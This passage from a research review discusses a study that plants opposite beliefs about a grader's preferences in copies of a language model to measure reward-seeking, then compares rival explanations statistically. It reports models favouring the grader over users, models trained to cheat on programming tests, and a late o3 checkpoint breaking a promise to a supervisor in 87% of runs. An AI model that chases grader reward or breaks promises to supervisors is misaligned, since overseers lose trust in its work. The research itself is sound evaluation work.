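Any test that changes the environment is hard to interpret because the observer has to guess what the system believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes an observer who is unsure of a system's model of the world and so can only narrow down the set of actions it might take. With a language model, researchers can instead change the belief and keep the environment the same.

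Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) to distinguish two goals that normally lead to the same behavior. During training, an automatic *grader* scores a model's answers. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is to get a high score will act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, so no amount of data from such training can distinguish them.

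The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set of documents, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model responds. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If *R* is the share of answers in style *f*, the measure is

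$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite}),$$

with the other party always on the opposite side from the grader. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a fixed habit would produce no gap. It is as if one mouse learned that the cheese was on the left and another that it was on the right, while the corridor stayed the same.

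The documents need to include a party with opposing wishes, because in early trials they described only one party's wishes and models inferred that the others wanted the same. A model that cared only about its users could then follow the grader's style because it believed users liked it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party for the grader and leadership models on all four sets of tasks. The model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They may be right, since its gaps had moved toward users compared with the original model, but an auditor who didn't know about the training would have got the wrong answer. A better check came from two models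 that another group, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other.

The main experiment used four stages from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it in 40% of runs after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 24% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For a late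 version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

A null result would be harder to interpret. The researchers had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked, and models sometimes failed to recall the new facts during complicated tasks. The documents can also change behavior in unintended ways. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. More capable models may eventually notice that somebody has planted a belief.

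### Both standards on one model

The studies differ in what they ask an explanation to predict and in what they compare it with:

| Study | New behavior to predict | Rival without a goal or belief | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Held-out answers, framings and domains | Constant guess | For fitting only |
| Everitt and colleagues | Success on large tasks, from skill on small ones | Random action | No |
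| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* | Moves in altered mazes, with no fitted goal | None; compared with the best policy | No |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Held-out choices | Chance | No |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Held-out choices, then quality of work | Chance | No |
| Højmark and colleagues | Behavior after a change of belief | Fixed habit, which implies no gap | No |

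Some studies of decision-making come closer to a formal comparison. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compares a fitted decision model with a noise model that uses only how often each agent makes each choice. The decision model predicted held-out choices better in all 38 comparisons, by an average log score of 6.29 per game. But it also contains terms for bias and for repeating earlier choices, so it isn't a pure goal model.

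Other papers use the BIC, a rough approximation of the marginal likelihood. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a model in which agents take their partner into account had the best BIC for 68% of people and 53% of language-model agents. For people, its average lead over a model of social influence was 26.2 BIC points, or about 13 nats. Both models have four parameters, so the penalties cancel and the AIC, which approximates cross-validation, would show the same lead. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports both the AIC and the BIC for models of how players reason about their opponents, along with a Bayesian comparison across the whole group.

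No published study seems to have computed a full marginal likelihood and a held-out score for rival explanations of the same language model. The promise test allows a rough version of that comparison, which isn't in the paper. Suppose there were exactly 300 runs for each belief. Under the first explanation, the model does what it thinks the grader rewards, with a single reliability. Under the second, it breaks promises at a fixed rate whatever the grader wants. The third allows a separate rate for each belief, so it can combine a habit with some attention to the grader. With uniform priors, the log scores are:

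| Explanation | Early, marginal likelihood | Early, leave-one-out | Late, marginal likelihood | Late, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | −411.2 | −409.2 | −211.4 | −208.9 |
| Fixed rate | −379.2 | −377.1 | −418.4 | −416.4 |
| Separate rate for each belief | −372.7 | −369.2 | −212.9 | −208.7 |

For the early version, a fixed rate beats pure pursuit of the grader's approval by 32 nats on both standards, and separate rates beat both. Separate rates lead a fixed rate by 6.5 nats on marginal likelihood and by 7.9 on leave-one-out (standard error 4.2). For the late version, following the grader beats a fixed rate by more than 200 nats. The standards give different results only on whether the late version needs separate rates, with margins of 1.5 nats in one direction and 0.2 in the other.

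These scores treat the runs as independent, but all the runs for one belief use models trained on the same documents, so a quirk of those documents would affect every run. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern but used the same trained copies of the model. Training models on new documents would be a better check than adding more runs.

Nearly all the evidence for choosing between "follows the grader" and "fixed rate" comes from comparing copies with different beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the researchers had trained only the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing the task, the late version would have broken its promise in 87% of runs, and the two explanations would have tied on both standards.
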